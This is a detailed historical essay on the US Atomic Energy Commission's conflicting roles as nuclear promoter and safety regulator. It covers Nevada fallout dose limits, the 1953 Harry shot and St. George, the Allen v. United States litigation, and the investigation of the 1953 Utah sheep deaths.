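# The Atomic Energy Commission as Promoter and Safety Regulator

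## The agency and its two duties

The United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear weapons program from 1947 to 1975. From 1954 it was also responsible for encouraging private nuclear power and regulating its safety. The AEC took over the laboratories, factories and contracts of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Its staff and contractors made plutonium, tested weapons in Nevada and the Pacific, bought uranium, and studied radiation's effects on the body. They also told the public how dangerous this work was.

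An agency has a dual mandate when it must both promote a technology and protect the public from it. Critics came to see the AEC's dual mandate as a built-in conflict of interest, and in 1974 Congress passed an act to break up the agency and give the two duties to separate bodies. It is less clear how much of the AEC's conduct the dual mandate explains. The agency also made weapons, which Congress ranked above the other two duties, and its position towards the public was different in each of the three jobs.

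### What Congress told it to do

President Harry Truman signed the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August of that year. The fight over the bill, according to Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, was largely about whether civilians or the military would dominate the new agency. (Both men were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the AEC's regulatory work; they write that it placed no restrictions on their access to documents or on their conclusions.)

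Congress opened the Act with a declaration of policy that named public welfare, living standards, free competition and world peace as aims, all subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". Public health does not appear in that declaration or in the list of five major programs that follows it. Later in the Act, Congress directed the AEC to support research on protecting health during research and production, and allowed it to set such standards as it "may deem necessary or desirable to protect health". The AEC had wide discretion over when to set standards, and few outsiders to apply them to, because the government owned all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that made it.

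Eight years later the government gave up part of that monopoly. Power companies wanted access to the technology, and officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead in peaceful uses. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept defense as the paramount objective and added a program to "encourage widespread participation" in developing and using atomic energy for peaceful ends. The AEC was to pursue this program to the extent consistent with defense and with "the health and safety of the public", a phrase that recurs throughout the law.

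Read literally, this makes safety a limit on promotion, so the AEC could not trade one against the other. But Congress left the AEC to decide where that limit lay. Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of health and safety in the legislative history and little attempt to define the dangers. The 1954 committee reports contained the assurance that more participation in nuclear power "need not bring with it attendant hazards". For reactors meant to demonstrate that nuclear power was practical, Congress told the AEC to impose only "the minimum amount of such regulations and terms of license" that would let it meet its obligations. In 1957, when Congress limited what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident, it put both duties into one clause: "to protect the public and to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry".

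The AEC made weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated it, but its regulatory powers did not cover its own weapons work. Congress made it unlawful for any "person" to build or run a reactor without an AEC license, but defined "person" to exclude the AEC. It also exempted plants that contractors built or ran for the AEC, and excluded atomic weapons from the definition of facilities that needed a license. It authorized the AEC to develop weapons and to produce them with the President's consent, which the AEC had to obtain at least once a year.

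A power company that wanted a reactor had to file technical specifications under oath, obtain a construction permit, and then satisfy the AEC that the finished plant conformed to its application and to the law. Anyone whose interest the license might affect could demand a hearing and then go to court. A weapons test in Nevada involved no applicant and no license. AEC officials planned the explosion, set the limits on public exposure, arranged the measurements and judged whether the result was acceptable. Judging their own operation was a different, and arguably worse, problem than being too friendly to the companies they licensed. People who speak of the AEC's "conflict of interest" often confuse the two.

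Some projects were partly public and partly private. The AEC paid for and owned the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, while a private utility operated the plant and sold the electricity.

### Who decided what was safe

Formally, the five commissioners made the agency's decisions by a majority vote of those present. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent, and each had one vote. The first commissioners chose not to specialize, and every member was to be informed on every question of policy. This meant that no commissioner was specifically responsible for safety, though Mazuzan and Walker present the arrangement as a strength, and perhaps it was. The five were not always equally informed. Lewis Strauss, chairman from 1953 to 1958, was also President Eisenhower's special adviser on atomic energy, and in that role he saw information that his colleagues did not.

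A general manager ran the agency from day to day under the commissioners. Carroll Wilson, the first general manager, wanted field managers to bring him only problems that raised new and complex policy questions or affected the whole agency. Companies and universities did most of the work under contract. Under this system, people far from Washington whose main task was production or testing would have made many judgments about hazards.

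The statutes did little to prevent this. In 1946 Congress required divisions for research, production, engineering and military application, but none for health. The commissioners themselves added a Division of Biology and Medicine. It was the AEC's research office for radiation effects, so its scientists were the most likely to find evidence of harm. By the 1960s, a separate Division of Operational Safety dealt with safety in the agency's operations, including weapons tests. Both divisions answered to the same management as the weapons program. In Nevada, a test organization brought together AEC officials, weapons scientists and military staff for each series of explosions. Its manager decided whether a shot went ahead, with advice on the weather and the likely path of the debris.

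### Who could check it

The strongest outside body overseeing the AEC was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house of Congress. Congress required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and nearly all atomic legislation passed through it. Mazuzan and Walker call it a powerful and sometimes highly critical watchdog. But the committee generally favored nuclear development, and its members were as likely to press the AEC to go faster as to ask whether it was being careful. Chet Holifield, a California congressman on the committee, said of the race with the Soviet Union for civilian nuclear power, "The United States will not take second place in the contest." The committee had also drafted the 1954 Act, so it had some stake in the arrangement it was supposed to oversee.

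The federal Public Health Service monitored fallout around the Nevada site and studied people exposed to it. The Service had its own doctors and mission, but the AEC supplied part of the money, and the Service had no power to stop a test.

Advisory committees were weaker still. The President appointed the nine civilians on the General Advisory Committee, which by statute advised on materials, production, and research and development. The AEC could set up other boards as it liked. The main source of independent advice on exposure was the National Committee on Radiation Protection (NCRP), a private group of experts with no legal authority. The AEC had a representative on it and paid some of its members' travel expenses. Mazuzan and Walker report that in February 1947 the AEC asked to see an NCRP handbook on X-ray protection before publication, to make sure that it contained no secrets. The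 NCRP objected that X-rays were outside the AEC's jurisdiction. The AEC gave way, though the NCRP agreed to submit material that might be sensitive. The episode suggests that the NCRP had to defend its independence. A Federal Radiation Council, with a formal place in government, came only later.

Courts could review the AEC's licensing decisions, but a rancher downwind of a test had no license to contest. He could ask the AEC for compensation, and Congress authorized the agency to settle test-damage claims of up to $5,000. These settlements were final. For a larger amount, he would have to sue the United States and would face the discretionary-function exception, which bars suits over harm arising from government officials' policy judgments.

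Secrecy weakened every one of these checks. The 1946 Act created a category called restricted data, covering the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. The AEC decided what could be removed from the category. Anyone who unlawfully disclosed such data risked prison, or possibly death if they intended to injure the United States. Congress did not list health or fallout data in the definition, but debris can reveal information about the weapon that produced it. The United States learned of the first Soviet bomb in 1949 by detecting its radiation. The AEC could therefore have an honest security reason for withholding a fallout measurement, but it could also use security as a pretext, and an outsider without a clearance had little means of telling the difference. The Joint Committee could see secret material but could not freely discuss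 it with the people living near the test site.

### Radiation and its measurement

A nuclear explosion splits heavy atoms into lighter ones, many of them radioactive. Fallout is the radioactive debris that returns to the ground, some of it within hours and close to the site, some much later and far away. As the radioactive atoms decay, they give off alpha particles, beta particles or gamma rays. This radiation can strip electrons from atoms in living tissue, and the damage may kill a cell or cause a mutation.

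External dose is radiation received from fallout outside the body, chiefly gamma rays from the ground, which penetrate deeply. Internal dose comes from material that a person eats, drinks or inhales. Alpha and beta particles do not reach far into the body from outside, but a substance that emits them can lodge in an organ and irradiate the tissue around it. Doctors had learned this in the 1920s from workers who painted watch dials with radium and licked their brushes to a point. A gamma-ray meter held over a pasture measures roughly the dose a person standing there would receive, but not the dose a child receives from drinking the milk of cows that graze there.

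How long a radioactive substance stays dangerous depends on its half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay. Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid, has a half-life of eight days, so after eighty days, or ten half-lives, about one part in a thousand remains. Strontium-90, which collects in bone, has a half-life of about 29 years, so more than 99 percent remains after the same eighty days. An investigator who arrives three months late can still measure the strontium but will find almost no iodine.

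The documents of the period use several units of radiation. The roentgen measures exposure to X-rays or gamma rays by the ionization they produce in air. The rep, and the rad that replaced it, measure the energy absorbed by tissue. The rem adjusts that energy for its biological effect. The dose in rem equals the dose in rad times a factor, which is 1 for gamma rays and many times higher for alpha particles. For gamma rays from fallout, one roentgen corresponds to about one rad and one rem, so officials could often treat the three as the same. This shortcut fails for internal doses, because they depend on which organ holds the radioactive material and for how long.

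The harder disagreement was about low doses. In 1934 American experts proposed a "tolerance dose" for radiation workers of 0.1 roentgen a day because they thought smaller exposures were generally harmless. This is the threshold model, in which doses below a certain level cause no harm. Experiments on fruit flies then indicated that even small amounts of radiation could damage reproductive cells. By 1948 the NCRP had halved the limit, to 0.3 roentgen per six-day week, and renamed it a "maximum permissible dose" because, as Mazuzan and Walker explain, it thought no quantity of radiation was certifiably safe. In the linear model, which takes this view further, risk rises in proportion to dose from zero.

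The choice of model matters most when many people each receive a small dose. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 rem gave one person in a hundred a fatal cancer. On the linear model, a tenth of a rem would then give one person in 100,000 a fatal cancer. Nobody would notice a risk of that size in his own life, but if everyone in a country of 160 million received that dose, 1,600 people would die. If radiation is harmless below some threshold, and that threshold is above a tenth of a rem, nobody would die. An official could therefore sincerely say that the danger to any one person was negligible, and leave open whether people would die.

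The early radiation limits applied to workers. In 1953 the NCRP's international counterpart proposed a limit of one-tenth the occupational level for large groups of the public. The NCRP declined to adopt that limit for the population as a whole because it did not want to appear to hold workers and the public to different standards.

### Suppressed, delayed, disputed, unstudied

The AEC's dual role as promoter and safety regulator gave its officials a motive to hide bad news, but the motive alone doesn't show that they did. Critics of the agency have tended to use "suppression" for four different things that can leave the public uninformed about a hazard.

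A finding was *suppressed* if somebody had actually reached it and somebody with authority over it, knowing what it was, withheld it from outsiders or had it altered, for reasons other than doubts about its truth or a real military secret. The evidence has to show both the finding and the act, such as a report together with an order to withhold it, or two drafts with the damaging result missing from the second. The reasons officials wrote down matter a good deal. An objection that a dose estimate rests on too few milk samples is ordinary criticism, but an objection that the estimate will alarm the public or encourage lawsuits points towards suppression.

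A finding was *delayed* if it came out later than it could have and the record does not show that anyone held it back for such reasons. This includes findings held up by slow review or cautious classification. If papers later show that delay was the purpose, the finding counts as suppressed, even though it was eventually published.

A finding was *disputed* if other scientists or officials contested it on its merits and the argument was open to outsiders, even if the objectors had an interest in the outcome or were wrong. Officials can also suppress a finding that is disputed inside their agency by using the unresolved argument as an excuse to publish nothing.

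A question was *unstudied* if nobody took the measurements or followed the people exposed, so there was no finding to hide. This can be innocent, as when the instruments did not exist or nobody had thought of the hazard. It can also be a choice, and records of a refused proposal or a canceled survey would be evidence of that. Deciding not to look may do as much harm as suppressing a finding, and it is harder to prove because it leaves no result in the files.

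## Dose limits and public statements in Nevada

In 1950 the AEC chose an area of Nevada for testing atomic bombs, and President Truman approved the choice. Between 1951 and 1962 the agency exploded more than a hundred bombs there in the open air, according to *Allen v. United States* (Logan, 1987), an appeals court's ruling on claims by people who lived downwind. The AEC adopted detailed plans for each explosion, with separate plans for protecting the public and for informing it.

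Logan wrote that officials had expressly balanced public safety against what they felt to be a national necessity. They were in a hurry when the first series, Ranger, began in January 1951. Thomas Shipman, who wrote its radiation safety report, explained that a study of airborne particles needed equipment and an organization that "could not be brought together in the time available". The trial judge's opinion in the same lawsuit, *Allen v. United States* (Jenkins 1984), quotes Shipman's report and many other internal papers of the test program.

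The Nevada site's main safety advantage was that few people lived nearby. Gordon Dunning's *Radiological Safety for the Nevada Test Site*, a preliminary AEC brochure from 1957, described about 600 square miles of closed land next to 4,000 square miles of Air Force gunnery range, with sparsely populated country beyond. *Cancer Incidence in an Area of Radioactive Fallout* (Johnson 1984) reports that the AEC usually tested when the wind was not blowing towards Las Vegas or Los Angeles. This spared the cities and sent much of the debris east, over ranches and small towns such as St. George, Utah, about 140 miles from the explosions.

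Under the linear model, exposing thousands of people instead of millions was the less harmful choice. But it meant that the same few towns received fallout repeatedly, which gave their residents a strong claim to be told about it. Johnson quotes Lewis Strauss, the AEC's former chairman, as saying that the tests "apparently always plaster" St. George, but does not say when or where Strauss said it.

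### A limit borrowed from workers

For Ranger, the safety staff were prepared to tolerate large doses off the site. In a passage that Jenkins quotes, they assumed that any member of the public could receive up to 25 roentgens "without danger". Between 25 and 50 roentgens, they would consider asking people to stay indoors, change clothes and bathe. Above 50 they would consider evacuation, though they did not expect doses anywhere near this high. A worker on the site needed advance permission for a single exposure above 0.6 roentgen. One reason the staff gave for treating the public differently was the "somewhat delicate public-relations aspect of the affair". Drastic action might disturb people, so they would avoid it unless it was clearly essential.

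After Ranger, the AEC turned to the limit for radiation workers, which was 0.3 roentgen a week, or 3.9 roentgens over thirteen weeks. In October 1951 Shields Warren of the Division of Biology and Medicine let test personnel receive the full 3.9 roentgens at any rate within thirteen consecutive weeks. For the 1953 tests, which lasted about thirteen weeks, the AEC applied the same limit to everyone living nearby. Residents could therefore receive all 3.9 roentgens in one morning of heavy fallout without exceeding the limit, although that dose would have exceeded a weekly limit of 0.3 roentgen.

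| Tests | Guide for the public's external gamma dose | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger, early 1951 | Up to 25 roentgens assumed to be without danger | Jenkins |
| Buster-Jangle, autumn 1951 | 0.3 roentgen a week, later added up over as many as 10 weeks | Dunning |
| Tumbler-Snapper, spring 1952 | 3 roentgens in any 10 weeks | Dunning |
| Upshot-Knothole, spring 1953 | 3.9 roentgens in 13 weeks, "whenever possible" | Dunning |
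| Recommendation of an AEC committee, 1954 | 3.9 roentgens a year | Dunning |
| Plumbbob, 1957 | 3.9 roentgens from the whole series | Dunning |

In his entry for Ranger, Dunning cited the official volume of Ranger reports and wrote that it contained no statement on off-site exposures. Jenkins found the 25-roentgen passage in that same volume. Dunning may have missed an appendix, but his entry left the loosest limit out of the agency's history of its limits.

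The limit on radioactivity in the air also changed quickly. In May 1951 the committee planning the Jangle tests proposed that the air in inhabited places should contain no more than one microcurie of radioactive particles per cubic meter, averaged over a day. (The microcurie measures how many atoms decay each second.) In July the committee raised the figure to 100. The highest concentration that the AEC had measured in a populated area by 1957 was 1.29 microcuries, in St. George in May 1953, which was above the first limit but far below the second. In January 1954 the committee dropped the air limit. Its members explained that they had meant it only as a way of estimating gamma doses at ground level, and now had better methods.

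In February 1954 an AEC committee that had studied the whole Nevada operation explained why the public needed a lower radiation limit than workers. People off the site had not volunteered, and they included pregnant women and young children. The committee mentioned an international proposal to set the public's limit as much as ten times lower than the workers', but settled on 3.9 roentgens a year, a quarter of what a worker could accumulate. It was fairly certain that nobody would suffer significant injury even at two or three times that level, but conceded in the next sentence that "there is no threshold to significant injury in this field". It also warned that deliberately departing from accepted limits would weaken the AEC's legal position.

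By 1957 the limits for the public were no longer stricter than those for workers in every respect. The AEC's new criteria for workers allowed 3 roentgens in thirteen weeks and 5 in a year, though test managers could make exceptions. The guide for the public during Plumbbob remained 3.9 roentgens, all of which could come from a single exposure. Within that guide, a child in southern Utah could receive more in one day than a worker on the site could normally receive in three months. The AEC later made the public limit stricter. *Health Aspects of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Dunning, 1964) gives the criterion as 10 roentgens in 10 years.

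All these figures were for external dose only. Staff usually estimated the dose from a meter reading taken a few hours after the explosion. They assumed that the radiation would fade at a known rate and that frame houses would block some of it. Under the 1957 rules, for example, a reading of 0.36 roentgen an hour three hours after a shot meant a total dose of about 3 roentgens. The guide set no separate limit for children. Dunning saw no need to restrict food or water where the fallout was too light to require evacuation.

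A town's estimated dose was also only an average. During Plumbbob the AEC gave film badges, which record a wearer's gamma exposure, to selected residents around the site. A later analysis of the readings found that the average person received less than half the dose shown on the fallout maps, which supports Dunning's claim that his method tended to overestimate doses. But individual readings varied widely. In Goldfield, Nevada, a town of 220 people with an estimated dose of 1.9 roentgens, the same analysis implied that eleven residents had exceeded 3.9 roentgens. With a revised estimate of 1.1 roentgens, the number fell to three.

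### The Harry shot

The AEC exploded Harry, a 32-kiloton device on a 300-foot tower, at 5:05 a.m. on 19 May 1953. It was the ninth shot of Upshot-Knothole, the series that the government later conceded had caused the heaviest contamination. The test manager let the shot go ahead, and the test organization initially expected the fallout to drift southeast. Jenkins found that by then the organization could readily see that a device this size on a tower this height would probably produce heavy fallout somewhere.

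Monitors measured more than one roentgen an hour on Highway 93 in Nevada, directly in line with St. George. Frank Butrico, the monitor posted in the town, testified that nobody warned him. He learned the cloud had arrived when his own instruments began to register it at 8:50. Between 9:15 and 9:30 his meter went off its scale, which ended at 0.35 roentgen an hour. He telephoned William Johnson, a radiation safety official at the test site, who told him to check the instrument, take another reading elsewhere and wait.

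At about 9:45 Butrico called again. The test site still had no concrete plan beyond washing cars and telling people by radio or television to go indoors, and Butrico did not know whether St. George had a radio station. The mayor suggested one in Cedar City and arranged the announcement himself. It probably went out at about 10:15, nearly an hour and a half after the fallout arrived. Most people were indoors by about 10:30, and by early afternoon the town was returning to normal. No monitors were on hand to warn Hurricane or Kanab, farther east.

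Around noon Butrico found high readings in his hair. He told Johnson he was going to wash, and Johnson thought it was a good idea. Butrico showered several times, bought new clothes in town and threw away the old ones, on advice from the site. Neither man suggested telling the residents to do the same. Butrico testified that in retrospect he should have realized that what was good enough for him was good enough for the town. But he doubted that an announcement would have worked, since many people would have missed or ignored it. Jenkins answered that one monitor could not educate a town in a morning, and that the AEC had had three earlier test series in which to do it.

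Dunning's brochure gives total external doses from all tests before Plumbbob of 3.0 roentgens for St. George and 4.2 for Hurricane. About fifteen people at a motor court near Bunkerville, Nevada, might have received up to 6 roentgens. By 1964 Dunning put the highest dose to any individual near the site at 13.5 roentgens, and counted about thirty people between 6 and 10.5. These estimates leave out the much larger thyroid doses that children received from contaminated milk.

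The figure for St. George looks a little low. Butrico's meter went past 0.35 roentgen an hour more than four hours after the shot. Under Dunning's rule, a reading that high so long after the shot implies more than 3 roentgens from Harry alone, because older debris fades more slowly and so delivers a larger total dose for the same reading. But a few readings by one man are a poor basis for a town's average, and debris on Butrico may have affected them. Estimates for the open country differ far more. The AEC's 1954 committee put the highest off-site gamma exposure from Harry at 12.5 roentgens, for someone who stayed outdoors at that spot indefinitely. Johnson reports a calculation of 100 rad for part of the highway between St. George and Cedar City, but his source is a 1982 conversation with Harold Knapp, a former AEC scientist, so it deserves less weight.

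### Reassurance instead of figures

Before Upshot-Knothole, the AEC had decided to announce fallout levels after each shot. It abandoned this plan after the second shot, when the dose at Lincoln Mine, Nevada, appeared to be approaching the permitted maximum. For the rest of the series, including the Harry shot, its statements were "confined to reassurances". The AEC published its evaluated figures later, in a semiannual report to Congress.

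Officials had a finding and planned to release it, but dropped the plan when the finding became unwelcome, which comes close to suppression. The Lincoln Mine figure was an early interpretation and might have been wrong, but that doubt would justify withholding only that figure, not every reading for the rest of the series. After the Harry test, monitors also decided against taking a number of milk samples, to avoid arousing public concern.

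Nine days after the Harry test, General Fields, an AEC official, told a military liaison committee that the agency had "no right to subject the public to the radiation permitted for its own employees". At the time, the AEC's numerical guide for both the public and its employees was 3.9 roentgens in thirteen weeks.

The AEC had two main reasons for saying so little, the first of which was fear of panic. According to the 1954 committee, test managers had considered specific fallout warnings several times and decided that the public was not well enough educated to receive them. Up to then, they had evacuated people in advance only once, from Groom Mine. The fear of panic had some basis, because the AEC had caused serious public concern before one of the Jangle shots by parking evacuation buses in Caliente, Nevada.

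The committee complained that the AEC had parked the buses without explaining why. It made the same complaint about the roadblocks, where drivers could not understand why crews were checking and washing their cars while officials were calling the fallout harmless. Nobody objected in the same way to roadblocks that protected drivers from the bomb's flash, a danger they could see and understand. The committee thought that the lack of information had contributed to repeated flare-ups of concern, and that the public "has not been adequately informed of the extent and nature of the hazard". The AEC was largely responsible for any public ignorance that made it hard to warn people.

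Residents cooperated when the agency asked for their help. During Plumbbob it offered film badges to everyone in Alamo, Nevada, a town of about 300 people, and only a dozen or so refused. The monitors who ran the program considered this willingness their major finding. It suggests that officials had underestimated the residents, though it does not prove that warnings in 1953 would have gone well, since wearing a badge is easier than staying calm under a radioactive cloud.

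The second reason was that many officials probably believed the doses were harmless. The Ranger staff compared 25 roentgens with the dose patients received in "an only moderately complete X-ray examination". For Harry, Dunning calculated that the lungs of people in St. George received between 115 and 230 millirem (thousandths of a rem) from the air they breathed, less than they got in a month from natural radioactivity. He put the average external dose among the 100,000 people in the most affected communities at 0.6 roentgen over six years.

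An average that small was reassuring only if doses below some threshold were harmless, and the 1954 committee had said that there was no such threshold. Dunning's figures imply a combined dose of about 58,000 roentgens among 100,000 people. At the illustrative risk used earlier, one fatal cancer for every 10,000 rem, that would mean about six deaths. The weapons program might have justified that many deaths, but it would be wrong to say there was no danger.

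AEC staff also knew that their gamma readings left out part of the dose. In 1949, before the Nevada site opened, an AEC study called Project Gabriel examined the danger of taking fallout into the body. In December 1951 a preliminary report on the Buster-Jangle fallout program warned that survey meters measuring activity on the ground could not assess the internal hazard from the air. Yet the AEC did not systematically measure what residents had absorbed. Arthur Wolff of the Public Health Service wrote in 1962 that "no one was looking at the internal exposure picture" in 1953, and that people had tacitly assumed there was no hazard. The belief that the doses were harmless may have been sincere, but it was mostly untested for internal doses.

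The AEC did improve its dealings with the public. After the 1954 report it made more use of lectures, films and small pamphlets. For Plumbbob, it and the Public Health Service divided the surrounding country into seventeen zones and put a technically qualified man in each to live there and get to know the families. New rules called for asking people to stay indoors before heavy fallout arrived and telling those caught outside to bathe and change their clothes. But the rules applied where someone staying outdoors indefinitely would receive about 10 roentgens, so it is not clear that they would have covered St. George on the morning of Harry.

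### *Allen v. United States*

In 1979 residents of Utah, Nevada and Arizona, and relatives of residents who had died, sued the United States over cancers and leukemias that they blamed on the tests. The suit eventually had 1,192 named plaintiffs. Jenkins, a federal judge in Utah, tried 24 of the claims without a jury as representative cases in the autumn of 1982. In May 1984 he found for the plaintiffs on nine claims and for the government on fourteen, and left one open.

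Jenkins called the monitoring "persistently negligent in philosophy and action". The AEC had employed 37 off-site monitors for Upshot-Knothole, compared with 198 for Plumbbob four years later, and the last of the 37 had left within five days of the final shot. Workers had worn film badges since Ranger, but hardly any residents wore them until 1957. Jenkins wrote that there was more direct information on strontium-90 in the bones of people in Nepal than in St. George. He also found the warnings deficient because the AEC had not adequately explained the long-term risks, had not taught people how to protect themselves, and had told them too little too late at crucial moments.

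Jenkins judged the AEC against the best scientific knowledge of the time, a demanding standard for a new and hurried program, and he had thirty years of hindsight. But film badges were already old technology in 1951, and his harshest points about warnings came from the AEC's own 1954 committee.

The government appealed, relying first on the Federal Tort Claims Act's discretionary-function exception, which applies even if officials abused their discretion. Jenkins had tried to avoid the exception by separating high policy, which it protects, from the work of the staff who carried it out. After his judgment, the Supreme Court rejected that approach in a case about aircraft inspections, ruling that the exception depends on whether the conduct involved a policy judgment, regardless of the official's rank.

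In 1987 Logan and his two colleagues reversed all nine awards on appeal. Congress had told the AEC to protect health but not how, so every choice about monitors, badges and announcements was the AEC's to make. The plaintiffs could not identify any specific monitoring or information procedure that the AEC had ordered and its staff had failed to follow. They argued only that the government could have made better plans, which Logan thought "probably correct" but not enough. He called the question of negligence "irrelevant". The court did not consider whether the AEC had breached a duty to the public or caused the plaintiffs' illnesses. Nor did it find that the warnings were adequate, so the reversal did not clear the AEC's safety program.

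Logan also corrected Jenkins on the 25-roentgen assumption. Jenkins had attributed it to test-site staff departing from the agency's policy, but Logan pointed out that it came from the official operations plan for Ranger. The correction helped the government's legal defense, since staff who follow an official plan share its immunity. But it reflects badly on the AEC, because it means the loosest limit was official.

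The third judge, McKay, reluctantly agreed with the result. He accepted Jenkins's findings as well supported, including the finding that the failures had caused suffering and death from cancer among the plaintiffs. But he thought the exception protected decisions about how to inform residents without alarming them. In his view, the victims had unfairly borne the burden of the tests alone, but only Congress could compensate them. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1988 (Tenth Circuit, 1998).

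Other judges had taken a narrower view of official discretion. In *Bulloch v. United States* (1956), a suit over livestock, the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah treated a duty to give timely warning as almost too obvious to argue, and saw no evidence that any official had discretion to endanger people negligently. In a case brought by 220 people who had worked at the test site, Judge Norris of the Ninth Circuit upheld a refusal to grant the government summary judgment under the discretionary function exception.

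Under the rule in *Allen*, an agency that judges its own safety runs less legal risk if its promises to the public are vague. McKay noted that the government could have lost its immunity if staff had departed from the AEC's safety plans or carried them out negligently. If the plan for Harry had required a radio warning within thirty minutes of the first high reading, the delay in St. George might have supported a claim, but the AEC had written no such requirement.

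## The 1953 sheep deaths

Sheep owners around Cedar City, Utah, sued over the 1953 tests twenty-four years before the residents in *Allen* did. The sheep died within weeks and in obviously large numbers, while cancer can take decades to appear. The AEC led the investigation into whether its own bombs had killed the sheep, and government lawyers then used its findings to defend the agency in court.

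The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah found in 1982 that 11,710 sheep had been grazing between 40 miles north and 160 miles east of the test site. Of these, 1,420 lambing ewes and 2,970 new lambs died in the spring and summer of 1953. The dead ewes alone were 12 percent of all the sheep. Owners in the area considered a loss of 1 to 3 percent normal, according to a veterinarian's memorandum filed with the Atomic Energy Commission's *Report on Sheep Losses Adjacent to the Nevada Proving Grounds*.

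Two shots contributed most of the fallout on the herds. Nancy, on 24 March, sent debris north over the winter ranges, and Harry, on 19 May, sent debris east over Cedar City. Judge Christensen wrote in 1956 that when the test series began, the Bulloch family's herd was about fifty miles northeast of the site, moving towards Cedar City for shearing and lambing. The owners said the deaths were heaviest between 1 May and about 25 May. Many sheep therefore died before Harry, and if radiation killed them, it must have come mainly from Nancy.

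### What the veterinarians reported

The ewes had scabs and sores on their faces, ears and backs. Many lambs were stillborn or died soon after birth. A. C. Johnson, who had practiced in Cedar City for about thirty years, had never seen similar lesions or losses. The first veterinarians from outside the area, John Curtis and F. H. Melvin, suspected that radiation had played a primary role and worried about what that meant for people. They took their concerns back to Salt Lake City, according to the Utah State Archives' *Downwind in Utah* (2015).

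The AEC and the Public Health Service began investigating on 5 June. By then no carcasses remained, so the investigators examined a few survivors, which one of the owners had picked out because they had similar sores. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah later collected what the veterinarians had written:

- Monroe Holmes of the Public Health Service described full-term lambs about half the normal size. Most were stillborn, and the rest were too weak to nurse from ewes that had little or no milk.
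- Robert Thompsett, who ran a pet hospital at Los Alamos under an AEC contract, thought the sores "absolutely typical" of those on cattle burned by the first atomic test in 1945. He also mentioned an owner who had moved his sheep away in February, before the tests, and had seen no such symptoms.
- Robert Veenstra, an Army veterinarian, concluded that radiation was "at least a contributing factor". He based this on the sores, the radioactivity in several organs, and the strain of pregnancy on animals already in poor condition.

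Within days the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine was coordinating the inquiry nationally. The New York Times reported that twenty investigators met in Salt Lake City in early August. In October Paul Pearson, who led the work for the division, sent Veenstra new calculations of thyroid doses and asked whether he still held his opinion. Veenstra replied on 23 December that he had never relied on the thyroid alone.

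Two weeks later the AEC published its report, saying that the Public Health Service and the federal Bureau of Animal Industry concurred but not mentioning that any investigator had dissented. Utah's health department was said to have "reviewed" the report, and a local newspaper noticed the wording. Pearson may honestly have thought Veenstra was wrong, but he should then have answered him in the report instead of leaving him out.

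### The AEC's comparisons

The AEC concluded that radiation could not account for either the sores or the deaths. It estimated that the external gamma dose where the sheep had been was not significantly above 5 roentgens. Christensen later thought that the AEC's readings from the sheep's backs implied 30 to 100 roentgens, but he did not show the calculation. Even Veenstra considered the external dose negligible, and the serious argument was about the dose from what the sheep had eaten.

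The AEC tested bones from sheep that had died in the spring. Four young animals from herds with heavy losses averaged 0.00019 microcuries per gram, compared with 0.00014 in sheep from a herd without abnormal losses. The AEC considered this difference insignificant and both figures far too low to harm an animal. The comparison was sensible, because sheep killed by fallout should have had much more radioactivity in their bones than healthy ones. But four animals are a small sample, and nearly all the activity came from strontium-90 and its decay product, which remain after most fresh fallout has decayed. Veenstra argued that this much strontium-90 implied about a hundred times as much strontium-89, a shorter-lived form, along with other fission products. The results could suggest that the sheep had all taken in similar amounts of strontium-90, but they could not show that the fallout as a whole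 was harmless to weak, pregnant ewes.

The AEC could draw on thyroid experiments at Hanford, its plutonium plant in Washington State. The plant released iodine-131 from its stacks, and scientists there had been feeding the isotope to sheep for several years.

| Thyroid dose (reps) | What the AEC reported |
|---|---|
| 500 | Possible dose to sheep near Cedar City from Harry |
| 1,500 | Possible dose to sheep wintering in Nevada from Nancy |
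| 2,000 | Maximum for sheep exposed to both |
| 16,000 | Dose needed for changes visible under a microscope |
| 50,000 | Definite damage and progressive thyroid failure |
| 80,000 | Dose to test sheep that showed no gross effects after 43 days |

Using assumptions chosen to give a maximum, the AEC estimated a dose of 2,000 reps, only an eighth of the dose needed for visible damage. It also pointed out that this was one-fortieth of the dose its healthy-looking test sheep had received. The second comparison was less meaningful because, by the AEC's own figures, the test sheep's dose of 80,000 reps was more than enough to ruin a thyroid. A sheep could therefore look well for 43 days with a badly damaged gland.

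The late start weakened the thyroid evidence more than the bone evidence. When the investigators began work, 73 days had passed since Nancy, about nine half-lives of iodine-131. Less than one part in 500 of Nancy's iodine was left, compared with nearly a quarter of Harry's. They could measure iodine from Harry in the glands, but had to infer the dose from Nancy using fallout readings. Three-quarters of the 2,000 reps, including the part that could have killed sheep in early May, was therefore estimated indirectly. Pathologists found no significant thyroid damage in the tissues they examined, which is evidence against a large dose, but those glands came from sheep that had survived.

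Scientists at Los Alamos placed strontium-90 on sheep to test whether the sores were beta burns, caused by fallout on the skin. A dose of 25,000 reps produced deep ulcers on shaved skin within eight days. The same injury took 145,800 reps through a fleece, and the Utah herds had not yet been shorn when they were in Nevada. The burns and the Cedar City sores looked so similar to the naked eye that one "could easily be mistaken for the other". Under the microscope, however, the Cedar City specimens lacked the thickened new skin, damaged blood vessels and wasted follicles of the burns. Several common diseases could produce the changes they did show.

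This was the AEC's best evidence. The *Los Alamos Conference on Livestock Losses* also recorded the same sores in October 1953 on sheep from places with little or no fallout. The point about fleece was weaker, because many of the sores were on faces and ears, which have little wool. Disproving the burns would not settle the cause of death either. Veenstra had treated burns only as a sign of exposure, and called the question of external burns "largely irrelevant to the question of mortality".

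The AEC named no alternative cause. It noted that some of the sheep's livers had fatty changes typical of malnutrition, wasting diseases and a disorder of pregnancy. It promised that federal and state scientists would keep looking for the cause.

### The meeting in the firehouse

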